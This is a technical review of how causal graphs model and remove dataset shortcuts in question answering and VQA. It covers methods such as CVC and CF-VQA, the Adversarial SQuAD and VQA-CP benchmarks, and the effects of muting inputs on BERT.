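# Causal graphs of dataset bias in question answering: how shortcut paths are modelled and removed by muting inputs

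## Question answering, shortcuts and causal graphs: the background

Question answering is a machine-learning task in which a model receives a question and some material, usually a text or an image, and must answer the question. Models trained on large collections of such questions score well on the usual benchmarks, but many do so without using the whole input. A reading model may match words between the text and the possible answers and barely use the question. An image model may answer "white" to nearly any question that starts with "What color is the". Researchers call this way of reaching an answer a shortcut.

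In 2020 two overlapping groups of researchers began to describe these shortcuts using causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. They draw the inputs, the reasoning and the answer as a causal graph, treat the shortcut as one path through it, estimate how much that path contributes to the answer, and remove that contribution. *Counterfactual Variable Control for Robust and Interpretable Question Answering* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2020) did this for text, and *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) did it for images. Their approach resembles a slightly older and simpler one, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) tested on five tasks in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They train one model on the shortcut alone, then train the main model alongside it, so that the main model gains little by learning the shortcut again.

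### Three task formats

In multiple-choice reading, the input is a passage, a question and a short list of options, one of which is correct. Much of the material comes from school exams. RACE, the largest of the three multiple-choice datasets that Yu and colleagues use, has 97,687 exam questions about 27,933 texts. DREAM, also from exams, has dialogues as passages and three options per question. MCTest has children's stories as passages and four options per question.

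In span extraction, the model gets no answer options and has to mark where the answer begins and ends in the passage. The standard dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, with 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Since a predicted span can be partly right, researchers usually report F1, a score that gives credit for the words a predicted answer shares with the true one (here on a scale from 0 to 100).

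In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about an image, such as "What color is the dog?" Most models choose from a fixed list of a thousand or more answers that were frequent in training.

### Scores, probabilities and branches

All three formats therefore come down to picking from a set of candidates. For span extraction Clark and colleagues treat every word of the passage as a candidate for the start of the answer, and again as a candidate for its end. The model is a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters, and it computes one score for each candidate (the literature says "logit"). A formula called softmax turns the scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

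$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With three options and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all three changes nothing. If all three scores are equal, each option gets one third. Giving every answer the same constant score is therefore a simple way to make part of a network carry no information.

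Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the correct answers in the training examples. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so two models that assign the same probability to the correct answer have the same loss, even if they reach it in quite different ways.

A branch is a part of a network that takes its own input and produces its own scores. A network can have several branches, often on top of shared lower layers, and a formula called the fusion function combines their scores into one score per answer. Yu and colleagues build two branches for multiple-choice reading. The robust branch receives the passage, the question and the options, while the shortcut branch receives only the passage and the options and so has to choose an answer without the question.

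### What a shortcut is, and why ordinary tests miss it

A shortcut is a pattern that links part of the input to the answer in the training data but does not hold in general. Suppose a passage says that Anna took the train to Leeds to visit her aunt. The question is why Anna went to Leeds, and the options are "to visit her aunt", "to start a new job" and "to see a football match". Only the first option has its main words in the passage. A model that picks the option sharing the most words with the passage gets this question right. It will also get many similar questions right, as long as the people who write the wrong options tend to invent things the passage never mentions.

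If the football match is replaced with "to buy a scarf", the passage, question and correct answer stay the same, but two options now match the text and the word count no longer separates them. Yu and colleagues ran tests of this kind on BERT, a 2018 language model that they adapted to each dataset. On DREAM, it loses less than five points of accuracy when they leave out the question. On MCTest, the smaller version of BERT answered 68.9% of the ordinary test questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 63.9% when the researchers swapped one wrong option for the correct answer to a different question about the same passage, and to 20.2% when they swapped it for a sentence copied from the passage. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model must favour the copied sentence. Word matching is the obvious explanation, though the odd length of such an option may also play a part.

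The ordinary test did little to reveal shortcuts because researchers usually collect one body of data and split it at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then follow the same statistical patterns, including accidental ones, so a rule that exploits an accidental pattern in the training set works just as well on the test set. Such test data are called in-distribution, while test data that depart from the training set's patterns are called out-of-distribution.

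*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer indicated the answer, it did no better than chance, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than the shapes themselves. At least three rules solve the original task, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). No in-distribution test can distinguish these rules, because they all give the same answers on it.

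The data alone are not enough to identify which rule is the shortcut. People expect a classifier of stars and moons to go by shape, but that expectation comes from outside the dataset. Geirhos and colleagues point out that collecting more data does not solve this, because large datasets keep their systematic biases. A causal graph is one way to write down such expectations.

Deleting the suspect part of the input is rarely an option, because the task usually needs it. The words "What color" can lead a model to guess "white", but they also specify that the answer must be a color. Clark and colleagues make this point about the biases they study.

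### Two tests that change the pattern

A test that detects a shortcut has to break the pattern the shortcut relies on without changing the task. Much of the work on debiasing uses two such tests, one for span extraction and one for images.

The first is Adversarial SQuAD, from Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They add a sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph that looks as though it answers the question but does not. Their procedure has four steps:

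1. Alter the question so that it asks about something else, by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division and foreign television.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same grammatical or semantic type as the true one, from a prepared list. Here it is "Central Park".
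3. Join the two into a statement by means of about fifty hand-written rules: the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution.
4. Have crowdworkers repair the grammar, and have others throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the true answer.

AddSent tries each surviving sentence on the model and keeps the one that lowers the model's score the most. AddOneSent picks a surviving sentence at random and needs no access to the model. In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer as John Elway. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a strong system of the time changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

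AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. Human scores fell much less, from 92.6 to 79.5 on AddSent and to 89.2 on AddOneSent. The AddOneSent figure is fairer because AddSent takes the worst of up to five attempts, and so also includes ordinary human mistakes. Better language models narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the smaller BERT model scores 88.4 on the ordinary questions and 49.9 on AddSent.

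A model trained on examples with similar distractors can do well on this test, as Clark and colleagues note, and may learn little more than how to handle that kind of distractor. The scores are therefore informative about shortcuts only for models that have not trained on such examples.

The test for images is VQA-CP (Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors). Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* because VQA models tended to answer "2" to questions that begin with "how many" and "yes" to questions that begin with "is the", making little use of the picture. They pooled the training and validation parts of an existing dataset and divided the pool differently, without adding images or questions.

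First they grouped the questions by correct answer and by type, meaning the question's opening words. *MUTANT* (2020), a paper on training models for this kind of shift, reports 65 types. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into the same group if the answer to both is "white", but the dog question goes into a different group if its answer is "black". A greedy procedure then divided the groups between the training and test sets. It put one group into the test set, found the unassigned group that covered the most test-set words still missing from training, and put that group into the training set. It repeated these steps until the test set held about a third of the data, and the remaining groups went into training. Each pair of question type and answer therefore occurs in only one of the two sets, while nearly all the words and answers in the test set also appear in training.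 In the first version, the most frequent answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

The second version, VQA-CP v2, has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. Agrawal and colleagues trained existing models on it and compared their accuracy with the same models' accuracy on the ordinary split of the dataset, VQA v2.

| Model | What it uses | Accuracy on VQA v2 (%) | Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 (%) |
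|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular training answer for the type | Question type | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question-only network | Question | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| Stacked Attention Networks | Image and question | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling | Image and question | 59.71 | 36.33 |

The last model in the table won the VQA Challenge of 2016, but on the ordinary split it scores less than 17 points above a question-only network, which receives no image. Its score falls by 23 points on the new split. It still does much better than the question-only network there, so it does use the picture, but less than its ordinary score would suggest. The first row is slightly above zero on VQA-CP only because the human annotators sometimes disagreed about the answer. This near-zero score shows that the shift is extreme enough to make the most common training answer almost always wrong, so a model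 could gain something just by avoiding that answer.

### Causal graphs

*Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) describes a drug that helps patients recover by lowering their blood pressure but also hinders recovery because it is toxic. In the book's example, 83% of the patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 78% of those who did not. But when the patients are grouped by their blood pressure at the end of the trial, those who took the drug recovered less often in both groups: 87% against 93% among patients with low blood pressure, and 69% against 73% among those with high blood pressure. Comparing patients within each group leaves out the benefit of lower blood pressure and shows only the toxicity, so a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug should use the overall figures.

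If gender replaces blood pressure and the columns are swapped, the doctor should make the opposite choice from the same numbers and go by the figures for each group, because a drug can change blood pressure but not gender. Knowing which case applies requires information from outside the numbers, and a causal graph is a notation for that information.

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows, and an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. The drug example needs three arrows: from drug to blood pressure, from blood pressure to recovery, and from drug to recovery. Blood pressure is a mediator, a variable on the path between a cause and an outcome. The drug has an indirect path to recovery, through the mediator, and a direct path. Whether a path is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. The toxicity presumably works through some organ, and adding that organ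 to the graph would turn the direct path into another indirect one.

The graph records which variables depend on which, but not how. A structural causal model (SCM) adds the how: it is a causal graph together with a function that fixes each variable from its direct causes. Write $D$ for the drug, $B$ for blood pressure and $R$ for recovery:

$$B = f_B(D, U_B), \qquad R = f_R(D, B, U_R)$$

The $U$ terms stand for everything the model leaves unexplained, such as the patient's general health. By Pearl and colleagues' definition, $D$ is a direct cause of $R$ because $D$ appears in the function that sets $R$.

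We can use such a model to work out counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened to the same case if something had been different. In an invented example, let $D$ be 1 if a patient takes the drug and 0 otherwise, and let $B$ be 1 if the patient's blood pressure drops and 0 otherwise. Suppose blood pressure drops exactly when the patient takes the drug, and recovery is a score, $R = 5 + 3B - D + U_R$. A patient took the drug and scored 8. Without the last term, the formula gives 7, so $U_R$ must be 1 for this patient. If the same patient had not taken the drug, $D$ and $B$ would both have been 0 and, with $U_R$ still 1, the score would have been 6.

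We can also ask what the score would be if the patient had taken the drug but blood pressure had stayed where it would have been without it. Then $D$ is 1, $B$ is 0, and the score is 5, which reflects the drug's toxicity but not its benefit. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, shows why this mixed case matters with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. A manufacturer who wants to get rid of the headaches needs to know whether the drug would still work if each patient took only as much aspirin as he or she would have taken untreated. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces an earlier formal version of the problem to work in epidemiology by Robins and Greenland in 1992, and illustrates it with the question of how much of the effect of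 quitting smoking on heart attacks does not go through high blood pressure.

Such a quantity is very hard to measure in real patients, because the same person would have to be both treated and untreated. It is easier to measure in a trained network, which can be run repeatedly on the same example, with and without part of the input. In the graph that Yu and colleagues draw for multiple-choice reading, the passage, the question and the options take the place of the drug, and the mediator is the joint reasoning over all of them. Niu and colleagues likewise define language bias in VQA as the direct effect of the question on the answer. The researchers want to keep only the effect that passes through the mediator, whereas the doctor in the first example wanted the drug's overall effect, good and bad.

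## What a causal graph of question answering claims

### The graph for multiple-choice reading

For multiple-choice reading, Yu and colleagues draw a graph with five variables: the passage P, the question Q, the options O, the answer A, and a mediator R, which they call comprehensive reasoning. P, Q and O each have an arrow to R, and R has an arrow to A. P, Q and O also each have an arrow straight to A. As a structural causal model, this comes to two functions:

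$$R = f_R(P, Q, O), \qquad A = f_A(P, Q, O, R)$$

The path through R is the one to keep, and the direct arrows to A are the shortcuts. Along P → A, the passage affects the answer regardless of the question. Along Q → A, the question affects the answer regardless of the passage, as when a model picks the only option that names a person because the question starts with "who". Along O → A, a feature of the options, such as their length, determines the answer.

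Word matching, the shortcut in the example of Anna's trip to Leeds, compares the passage with the options, so no single arrow can represent it. The graph still allows it because $f_A$ receives both P and O and can combine them in any way. The shortcut branch therefore covers both arrows.

Yu and colleagues build no branch for the direct arrow O → A, because a model cannot choose among options it does not receive. They also build none for Q → A, because they assume the question writers have already removed it, for instance by putting a person's name in every option of a "who" question. This assumption is plausible for MCTest and DREAM, where BERT does no better than guessing when it isn't given the passage. It is less plausible for RACE, where BERT still gets 41.6% right without the passage, compared with 25% for guessing.

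The graph defines reasoning only by the inputs it uses. A model could find the passage sentence that shares the most words with the question, then pick the option closest to that sentence. This rule uses all three inputs, so it belongs to R in the graph. But few people would call it reasoning, and it would fail if someone added a lookalike sentence like those Jia and Liang wrote for Adversarial SQuAD.

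### The SQuAD version

In span extraction, the model marks its answer in the passage, so the researchers can mute only the question. They split the question into three groups of tokens. E holds the words that a part-of-speech tagger labels as nouns, names, numbers, symbols or foreign words. S holds punctuation and very common words such as "to" and "in". V holds everything else. They describe V as verbs and adverbs, although it also includes adjectives, negations and question words such as "where". In "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", E contains "city", "Tesla" and "1880", V contains "what" and "move", and S contains the rest.

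P, E, V and S each point to R and also directly to A. The graph has two shortcut branches, one without E and one without V. A model that ignores verbs could take "Tesla left the city of Chicago in 1880" as a reason to answer "Chicago", because the nouns and the year match. If it ignores nouns instead, it could be misled by "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". Yu and colleagues test on both kinds of sentence. The Tesla sentence comes from AddVerb, a set they commissioned from a linguist, and the Tadakatsu sentence is in the style of AddSent.

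The split of the question therefore matches the distractors in the tests. When the researchers trained without the branch that lacks V, F1 on AddVerb fell from 51.5 to 42.1, while F1 on AddSent rose from 56.3 to 57.7. By choosing the groups, the researchers decided which words a model might neglect, rather than deriving this from the graph.

### The graph for images

In the causal graph that Niu and colleagues draw for CF-VQA, the question and the image each point to a mediator K, which stands for the knowledge a model extracts from the two together, and K points to the answer. The question and the image also point directly to the answer. The direct arrow from the question represents language bias, such as answering "yellow" to any question about the color of bananas. The direct arrow from the image represents the effect of the picture regardless of what was asked.

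The appendix to *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* (2021) simplifies this further by merging all inputs into one variable X, with a path through a mediator and a direct arrow to the answer. The direct arrow stands for the question without the image in VQA, and for the passage without the question in span extraction. For span extraction, the researchers train on 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answers all lie in the first sentence of the passage. A model trained on these can learn to pick a span from the first sentence regardless of the question. The same graph covers these two unrelated shortcuts, so someone has to know the shortcut before the graph is useful.

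### A graph of the model or a graph of the data

The arrows in such a graph can describe either how a trained model computes its answer or how people produced the questions and answers in the dataset. The papers switch between these readings. Yu and colleagues appeal to common sense when they write that the question causes the answer, which is a claim about question answering in general, but the shortcuts in their graph describe how BERT behaves. Niu and colleagues mostly describe the model, since they ask what the answer would be if a machine received the question but had not extracted K.

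In the standard use of causal graphs, two variables are statistically independent if no arrows lead from one to the other and they have no common cause. The CVC graph has no arrow between the passage P and the question Q, and no common cause of the two. Read as a graph of the data, it implies that knowing the passage doesn't help predict the question. That is wrong, because a question about Anna's trip comes with a passage about Anna. The options also depend on the passage and the question.

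The CF-VQA graph has the same problem, as it contains no arrow between image and question. People tend to ask about things they can see. Niu and colleagues mention this tendency and note that in the first version of the VQA dataset, "yes" is the right answer to nearly 90% of the questions that start with "Do you see a". The graph is therefore incomplete as an account of the data, but it is fine as an account of the model, since a network receives both the image and the question as inputs and does not produce one from the other.

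*Overcoming Language Priors with Counterfactual Inference for Visual Question Answering* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead bases its graph on how annotators work. An annotator looks at an image, writes a question about it and gives the answer. The graph has three arrows: image → question, question → answer and image → answer. Unlike the CF-VQA graph, it omits K and includes an arrow from image to question, which makes the question a mediator.

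This reverses which path the researchers want to keep. In the CF-VQA graph, they want to remove the direct path from the question and keep the indirect path through K. Ren and colleagues, using the annotation graph, want to keep the direct path from the image and weaken the indirect one, image → question → answer. Applying CF-VQA's rule of subtracting the direct effect to the annotation graph would therefore remove the path worth keeping. Ren and colleagues also switch from describing the annotators to describing a model when they explain language bias as the model's failure to learn image → answer well, so that it answers from the question alone.

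Even work by the same author differs on this choice. *Robustness and cross-lingual transfer* (Yu, 2022), a doctoral thesis by the first author of CVC, applies both CVC and a later method to natural language inference, where a model has to decide whether one sentence implies another. In MNLI, a widely used training set for this task, pairs that share most of their words tend to be labelled "entailment", meaning that the first sentence implies the second. The chapter on CVC models this word overlap as a shortcut with its own branch, while the next chapter uses it as an example of a confounder, a variable C that affects both the input X and the label Y. The graph there is X ← C → Y, plus the arrow X → Y that a model should learn.

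A confounder calls for a different remedy. Let $do(X)$ mean that we set X ourselves instead of merely observing it. Then

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_c P(Y \mid X, c)\,P(c \mid X), \qquad P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid X, c)\,P(c)$$

The target of ordinary training is the left-hand formula, where the weight of each value of C depends on the input. If hurried crowdworkers tend to write one kind of sentence, their habits get most of the weight when the input contains such a sentence. In the right-hand formula, the weights are the same for every input. Yu approximates this formula without subtracting one path from another, by dividing the training data into groups where the pattern has different strengths and training a classifier that works in all of them.

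Overlap is an odd confounder because it is a property of the two sentences and can hardly be their cause. The crowdworkers' habits, which Yu also mentions, are a better candidate. The original CVC paper had already proposed adding annotators' preferences to a future graph.

| Graph | Arrows into the answer or label | Other arrows | What the researchers want to weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC, multiple choice | P, Q, O, R | P, Q, O → R | The direct effect of P and O |
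| CVC, SQuAD | P, E, V, S, R | P, E, V, S → R | The direct effects of P and parts of the question |
| CF-VQA | question, image, K | question, image → K | question → answer |
| Annotation graph for VQA | question, image | image → question | image → question → answer |
| Confounder graph for language inference | X, C | C → X | The link through C |

### The argument for removing direct arrows

The case for debiasing with the CVC and CF-VQA graphs has three premises:

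1. The direct arrows are shortcuts.
2. The effect of these arrows can be separated from the effect of reasoning.
3. Once the effect of the direct arrows is gone, what remains is reasoning.

The direct arrow from question to answer in VQA is only partly a shortcut. The words "what color" rule out "tennis" as an answer in any dataset, but they make "yellow" likely for bananas only in datasets where most bananas are ripe. Niu and colleagues call the narrowing of possible answers good language context and the habit of answering "yellow" bad language bias, but their CF-VQA graph has one arrow for both. Separating them would require adding a variable to the graph, such as the type of answer the question calls for.

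Earlier methods such as RUBi train with a question-only branch and then discard it. Niu and colleagues' CF-VQA instead keeps the branch at test time and subtracts its separate effect from the combined score, which they argue preserves the context. How much context survives depends on the fusion function and on K, which also receives the question. Their examples are encouraging. When asked whether something is large or small, RUBi tends to answer "yes" or "no", apparently because the question starts with "is this", while CF-VQA picks one of the two sizes. RUBi often answers "what kind" questions with "none", while CF-VQA gives answers such as "wood" or "frisbee".

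The accuracy figures fit this explanation less well. Niu and colleagues trained three base networks with two fusion functions each, and compared the subtraction with using the robust branch alone. On VQA-CP v2, subtraction raised accuracy by 4.6 to 19.0 points on yes/no questions, but by only 0.3 to 3.7 points on questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number. Those questions have by far the most possible answers, so ruling some out should help them most. Most of the gain probably comes from something else.

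Multiple-choice reading largely avoids the difficulty. If every option for a "who" question is a person, the word "who" doesn't rule out any of them, and a method loses little by discarding the word's direct effect.

### When a correlation counts as spurious

Whether the direct arrows are shortcuts also depends on what makes a correlation spurious, which researchers define quite differently. Gardner and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position, which Eisenstein discusses in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022). They hold that in a language understanding task, no single feature of the input, such as a word, should be informative about the label by itself. They call such tasks competency problems and regard every correlation between a single feature and the label as spurious.

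This criterion is too blunt for the graphs of question answering. If the word "color" were uninformative about the answer, "tennis" would have to be as common an answer to questions with that word as to questions without it, which is not the case in any sensible dataset. The criterion also treats the correlation between "what color" and answers that name some color the same as the correlation between "what color" and the answer "white". Eisenstein contrasts this criterion with an older idea from the study of causality, that a correlation is spurious if it arises without a direct causal explanation. On that view, the narrowing effect of "what color" is not spurious, because what someone asks determines what counts as an answer.

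Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make this more precise with two probabilities. Let $f$ be one feature of an input, $w$ the rest of the input, and $\ell$ a label. Write $L_f$ for the label an example would have with the feature in place, and $L_{\neg f}$ for its label with something else there instead. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example with the feature and the label $\ell$ would lose that label if the feature were different:

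$$\mathrm{PN} = \Pr\big(L_{\neg f} \neq \ell \;\big|\; f,\, w,\, \ell\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it and has another label would produce $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{PS} = \Pr\big(L_f = \ell \;\big|\; \neg f,\, w,\, \neg \ell\big)$$

They average necessity and sufficiency over contexts and define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency. They admit that this is strict, since context can modify the effect of nearly any feature in language. It is still useful to divide the features that are not sufficient by how necessary they are. The film title "Titanic" in a review has low necessity, because another title would leave the verdict unchanged. The word "not" often has high necessity, because removing it changes the meaning. A model should ignore the title, but it has to use "not" together with the surrounding words.

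In the question "What color is the dog?", with the answer "white", the word "color" has high necessity because replacing it with "breed" changes the answer. Its sufficiency is low because if we turn some other question into one about color, the answer will be a color but usually not white. "Color" is thus a necessary feature, and word overlap often is too. Joshi and colleagues give the example of "The doctor was paid by the actor", which implies "The actor paid the doctor". Changing one of the shared words in the second sentence usually destroys the implication, unless the new word is a synonym.

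Cutting the direct arrow completely would be a mistake for necessary features. Joshi and colleagues report that accuracy drops considerably when a debiasing method erases a necessary feature from a model's internal representation. They also point out that a feature can be linked to the label in two ways at once. Negation produces contradictions, and crowdworkers who have to write a contradiction tend to negate the first sentence. The question → answer arrow probably mixes a real effect with annotators' habits in the same way.

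*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines what it means for a predictor to ignore a piece of information. Let Z be information that should not influence the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the input we would have seen if Z had been $z$ and all else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to Z if $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all values $z$ and $z'$. An analyst has to choose Z, and Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that whether a dependence is spurious depends on how the model is used.

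In VQA, Z would have to be something narrower than the question, such as a habit of annotators that affects how they phrase it. Z cannot be the question itself, or even its opening words, because the answer should change when "what color" becomes "what shape". Neither the CVC graph nor the CF-VQA graph has a variable for such a habit.

Veitch and colleagues also show that the direction of the arrows between input and label matters. If we want to predict how many readers will find a product review helpful, the input causes the label, because the review's text affects the votes. If the spurious link comes from a common cause, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of Z, here the sentiment of the review. If we want to predict a film's star rating from the text of a review, the label causes the input, because the reviewer's opinion shapes the text. The output must instead be independent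 of Z, here the genre, among reviews with the same star rating. The two conditions generally conflict, and training for the wrong one can throw away useful information or fail to produce invariance.

In question answering, an input can affect the answer, or the answer can affect an input. In VQA, the question comes before the answer. In a reading test, a teacher may choose the correct answer first and then write wrong options to go with it, so the answer affects the options. The CVC graph has an arrow from the options to the answer, which is right for a model taking the test but not for a teacher writing it this way. Anyone testing invariance to some feature of the options would need to know which direction applies.

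### Can the shortcuts be separated, and what is left?

Even if the direct arrows carried only shortcuts, a method would still have to separate their effect from that of R or K. The branches do this only partly. A branch that does not receive the question cannot use it, but the robust branch receives every input, so it can match words between passage and options just as well as the shortcut branch. The graph does not rule this out, so the training procedure has to discourage it, and that procedure adds an assumption about how the evidence from the branches combines.

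In the smaller BERT model, Yu and colleagues let the branches share the lower ten of the twelve layers and update those layers using only the robust branch's errors. The graph shows a direct path and a separate path through R, but in the network both use mostly the same parameters.

A shortcut branch can also include valid inferences from the text. Suppose the passage says that Anna has been retired for years. A careful reader who did not know the question would still doubt the option "to start a new job". That inference uses only the passage and the options, so the graph counts it as a shortcut, and a method that removes the effect of P and O will remove it too.

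Yu and colleagues want the robust branch to keep only predictions that shortcuts could never achieve, on the premise that what remains is reasoning. But in ordinary examples the shortcut and the reasoning often lead to the same answer, as they do for Anna's visit to her aunt, so what remains leaves out part of the reasoning. It also includes any shortcut that no branch was built for, such as the rule that goes from the question to a sentence and from there to an option.

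A model may also be unable to do the reasoning. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a larger successor of BERT, on MNLI and tested it on pairs where most words overlap but the first sentence does not imply the second. It got 93.6% of such pairs right when they came from MNLI, but only 56.2% when they came from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS sentences contain constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and "probably". Some failures that look like a shortcut may therefore come from unfamiliar grammar, and removing the effect of overlap would not fix those.

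### Testing a graph instead of assuming it

Yu and colleagues, like Niu and colleagues, argue for their graph mostly from the nature of the task, and then measure the accuracy of the method they build on it. Accuracy is a weak test of a graph. When Niu and colleagues removed the arrow image → answer, accuracy on VQA-CP v2 changed by between −0.5 and +1.4 points across the same six combinations of network and fusion function. CF-VQA therefore works about equally well with either graph, and the results give little reason to prefer one.

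The same goes for the annotation graph. With a common base network, Ren and colleagues reach 60.95% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 53.55% for CF-VQA. But their method trains the model on mismatched pairs of images and questions, teaching it to lower the probability of the original answer. Mismatched images alone raise their baseline from 41.52% to 57.59%. They took the idea of training on mismatched images from earlier work, and it doesn't require a causal graph.

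A causal graph can be tested by checking whether the independences it implies hold in the data. The CVC and CF-VQA graphs imply that the inputs are independent of one another, which is false in the datasets. They imply almost nothing else that can be checked against the data, because every variable points to the answer and R and K are unobserved. The graph of Ren and colleagues has an arrow between every pair of its three variables, so it implies no independences and fits any dataset.

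Causal graphs are easier to test when they describe a model, because researchers can change a network's inputs and observe its output. Yu and colleagues do some of this when they mute inputs to decide which shortcut branches to build. The result applies to one trained network and provides little evidence about how the annotators worked.

For the data, the independence conditions from Veitch and colleagues come closest to a test in these works. Checking them requires only ordinary data that records Z or a stand-in for it, such as a film's genre. If the assumed graph is right, a predictor that fails the condition is not invariant, though meeting the condition does not prove invariance. Joshi and colleagues suggest a more laborious method, in which a language model replaces a feature with other words that fit the context, people label the changed examples, and researchers count how often the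 label changes. For VQA, this would mean rewording the questions and asking people to answer them again about the same pictures.

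## Muting an input: the operation and what it measures

The causal graphs for question answering define effects by comparing a network's output with and without some piece of information. To get the output without it, researchers mute a variable by replacing an input, or the output of a branch, with a null value that carries no information about the example. Yu and colleagues mark null values with an asterisk, so $q^*$ replaces the question $q$.

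### Three operations with one name

Yu and colleagues use "muting" for three operations that measure different things. In the simplest, they train a model $f$ on complete inputs, then blank the input $q$ at test time, computing $f(p, q^*, o)$ instead of $f(p, q, o)$. The result describes how this particular network behaves on a kind of input it never received in training.

They can also train a model $g$, called a partial-input baseline, that never receives the question, and compute $g(p, o)$. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to choose which part of the input to keep, reduce every training and test example to that part, train a new model from scratch, and test it on the reduced test set. The accuracy of $g$ measures how much the passage and options reveal about the answer in that dataset. It is weak evidence about $f$, because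 $g$ could use only patterns in the passage and options, while $f$ also had the question. The shortcut branches in CVC and CF-VQA are partial-input models too, except that CVC's branch shares some layers with the robust branch.

The remaining operation leaves the inputs unchanged and replaces a branch's output with a constant, usually the same score for every answer. The researchers stipulate what the branch would have contributed if it had received no input, rather than running a network on a blank input to find out.

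Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, reject both retraining and blanking as measures of what a full-input model relies on. Retraining produces a different model. Blanking tests the original model, but an unchanged answer may mean either that the model relies on the remaining input or that it behaves oddly because the blanked input is unusual.

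### BERT without the question or the passage

BERT's performance on DREAM dropped only slightly without the question, whether Yu and colleagues blanked the question or retrained the model without it. In their other muting experiments, they trained the smaller BERT model on complete examples and then blanked some of its inputs.

| What BERT receives | MCTest (%) | DREAM (%) | RACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
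| Passage, question and options | 68.9 | 61.5 | 64.7 |
| Passage and options | 52.5 | 57.1 | 51.0 |
| Question and options | 24.2 | 32.8 | 41.6 |
| Options only | 22.4 | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |

Without the question, BERT still does far better than guessing on all three datasets. Yu and colleagues conclude from these figures that the question's direct effect is negligible compared with the passage's, so they don't give the question a branch.

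We can check this by starting from the options alone and adding one input. Adding the passage raises accuracy by 30.1 points on MCTest, 23.7 on DREAM and 16.3 on RACE. Adding the question instead raises it by 1.8 points on MCTest and 6.9 on RACE, but lowers it by 0.6 on DREAM. The question's contribution on RACE is therefore not negligible, since it is over two fifths as large as the passage's. The options alone also beat guessing on RACE by nearly ten points.

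Some of those 6.9 points may come from general knowledge, because a well-informed student can often rule out an absurd option without reading the text. Ruling it out this way would be another valid inference that the CVC graph counts as a shortcut.

Yu and colleagues tried a shortcut branch that receives the question and the options, but only on MCTest, where it had almost nothing to learn. RACE would have been a better dataset for this experiment. With this as the only shortcut branch, accuracy on their four altered test sets averaged 50.6%, barely above the 49.6% of ordinary BERT. The branch with the passage and options gave 56.0%, and using both branches gave at most 54.4%. They explain that the question branch was hard to train.

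The size of an input's effect also depends on which other inputs are present. On RACE, the question adds 6.9 points when the passage is missing and 13.7 when it is present. Only the 6.9-point gain is evidence about the direct arrow from question to answer, because with the passage present the question can also act through the joint reasoning R.

### A question without its verb

Yu and colleagues blanked out words in SQuAD questions and measured F1. It was 88.1 with the complete question, 59.4 without the nouns, names and numbers (E), and 55.1 without the verbs and other remaining content words (V). It was 15.3 with both E and V blanked, and 12.4 without the question. Yu and colleagues interpret the scores of 59.4 and 55.1 as signs of shortcuts.

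These may not be shortcuts. Without V, "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" becomes "city did Tesla to in 1880?" A reader can still answer this if the paragraph connects Tesla with only one city in 1880, and there is nothing wrong with doing so. Without E, the question becomes "What did move to in?", which is much less informative but may still be enough if the paragraph mentions only one move.

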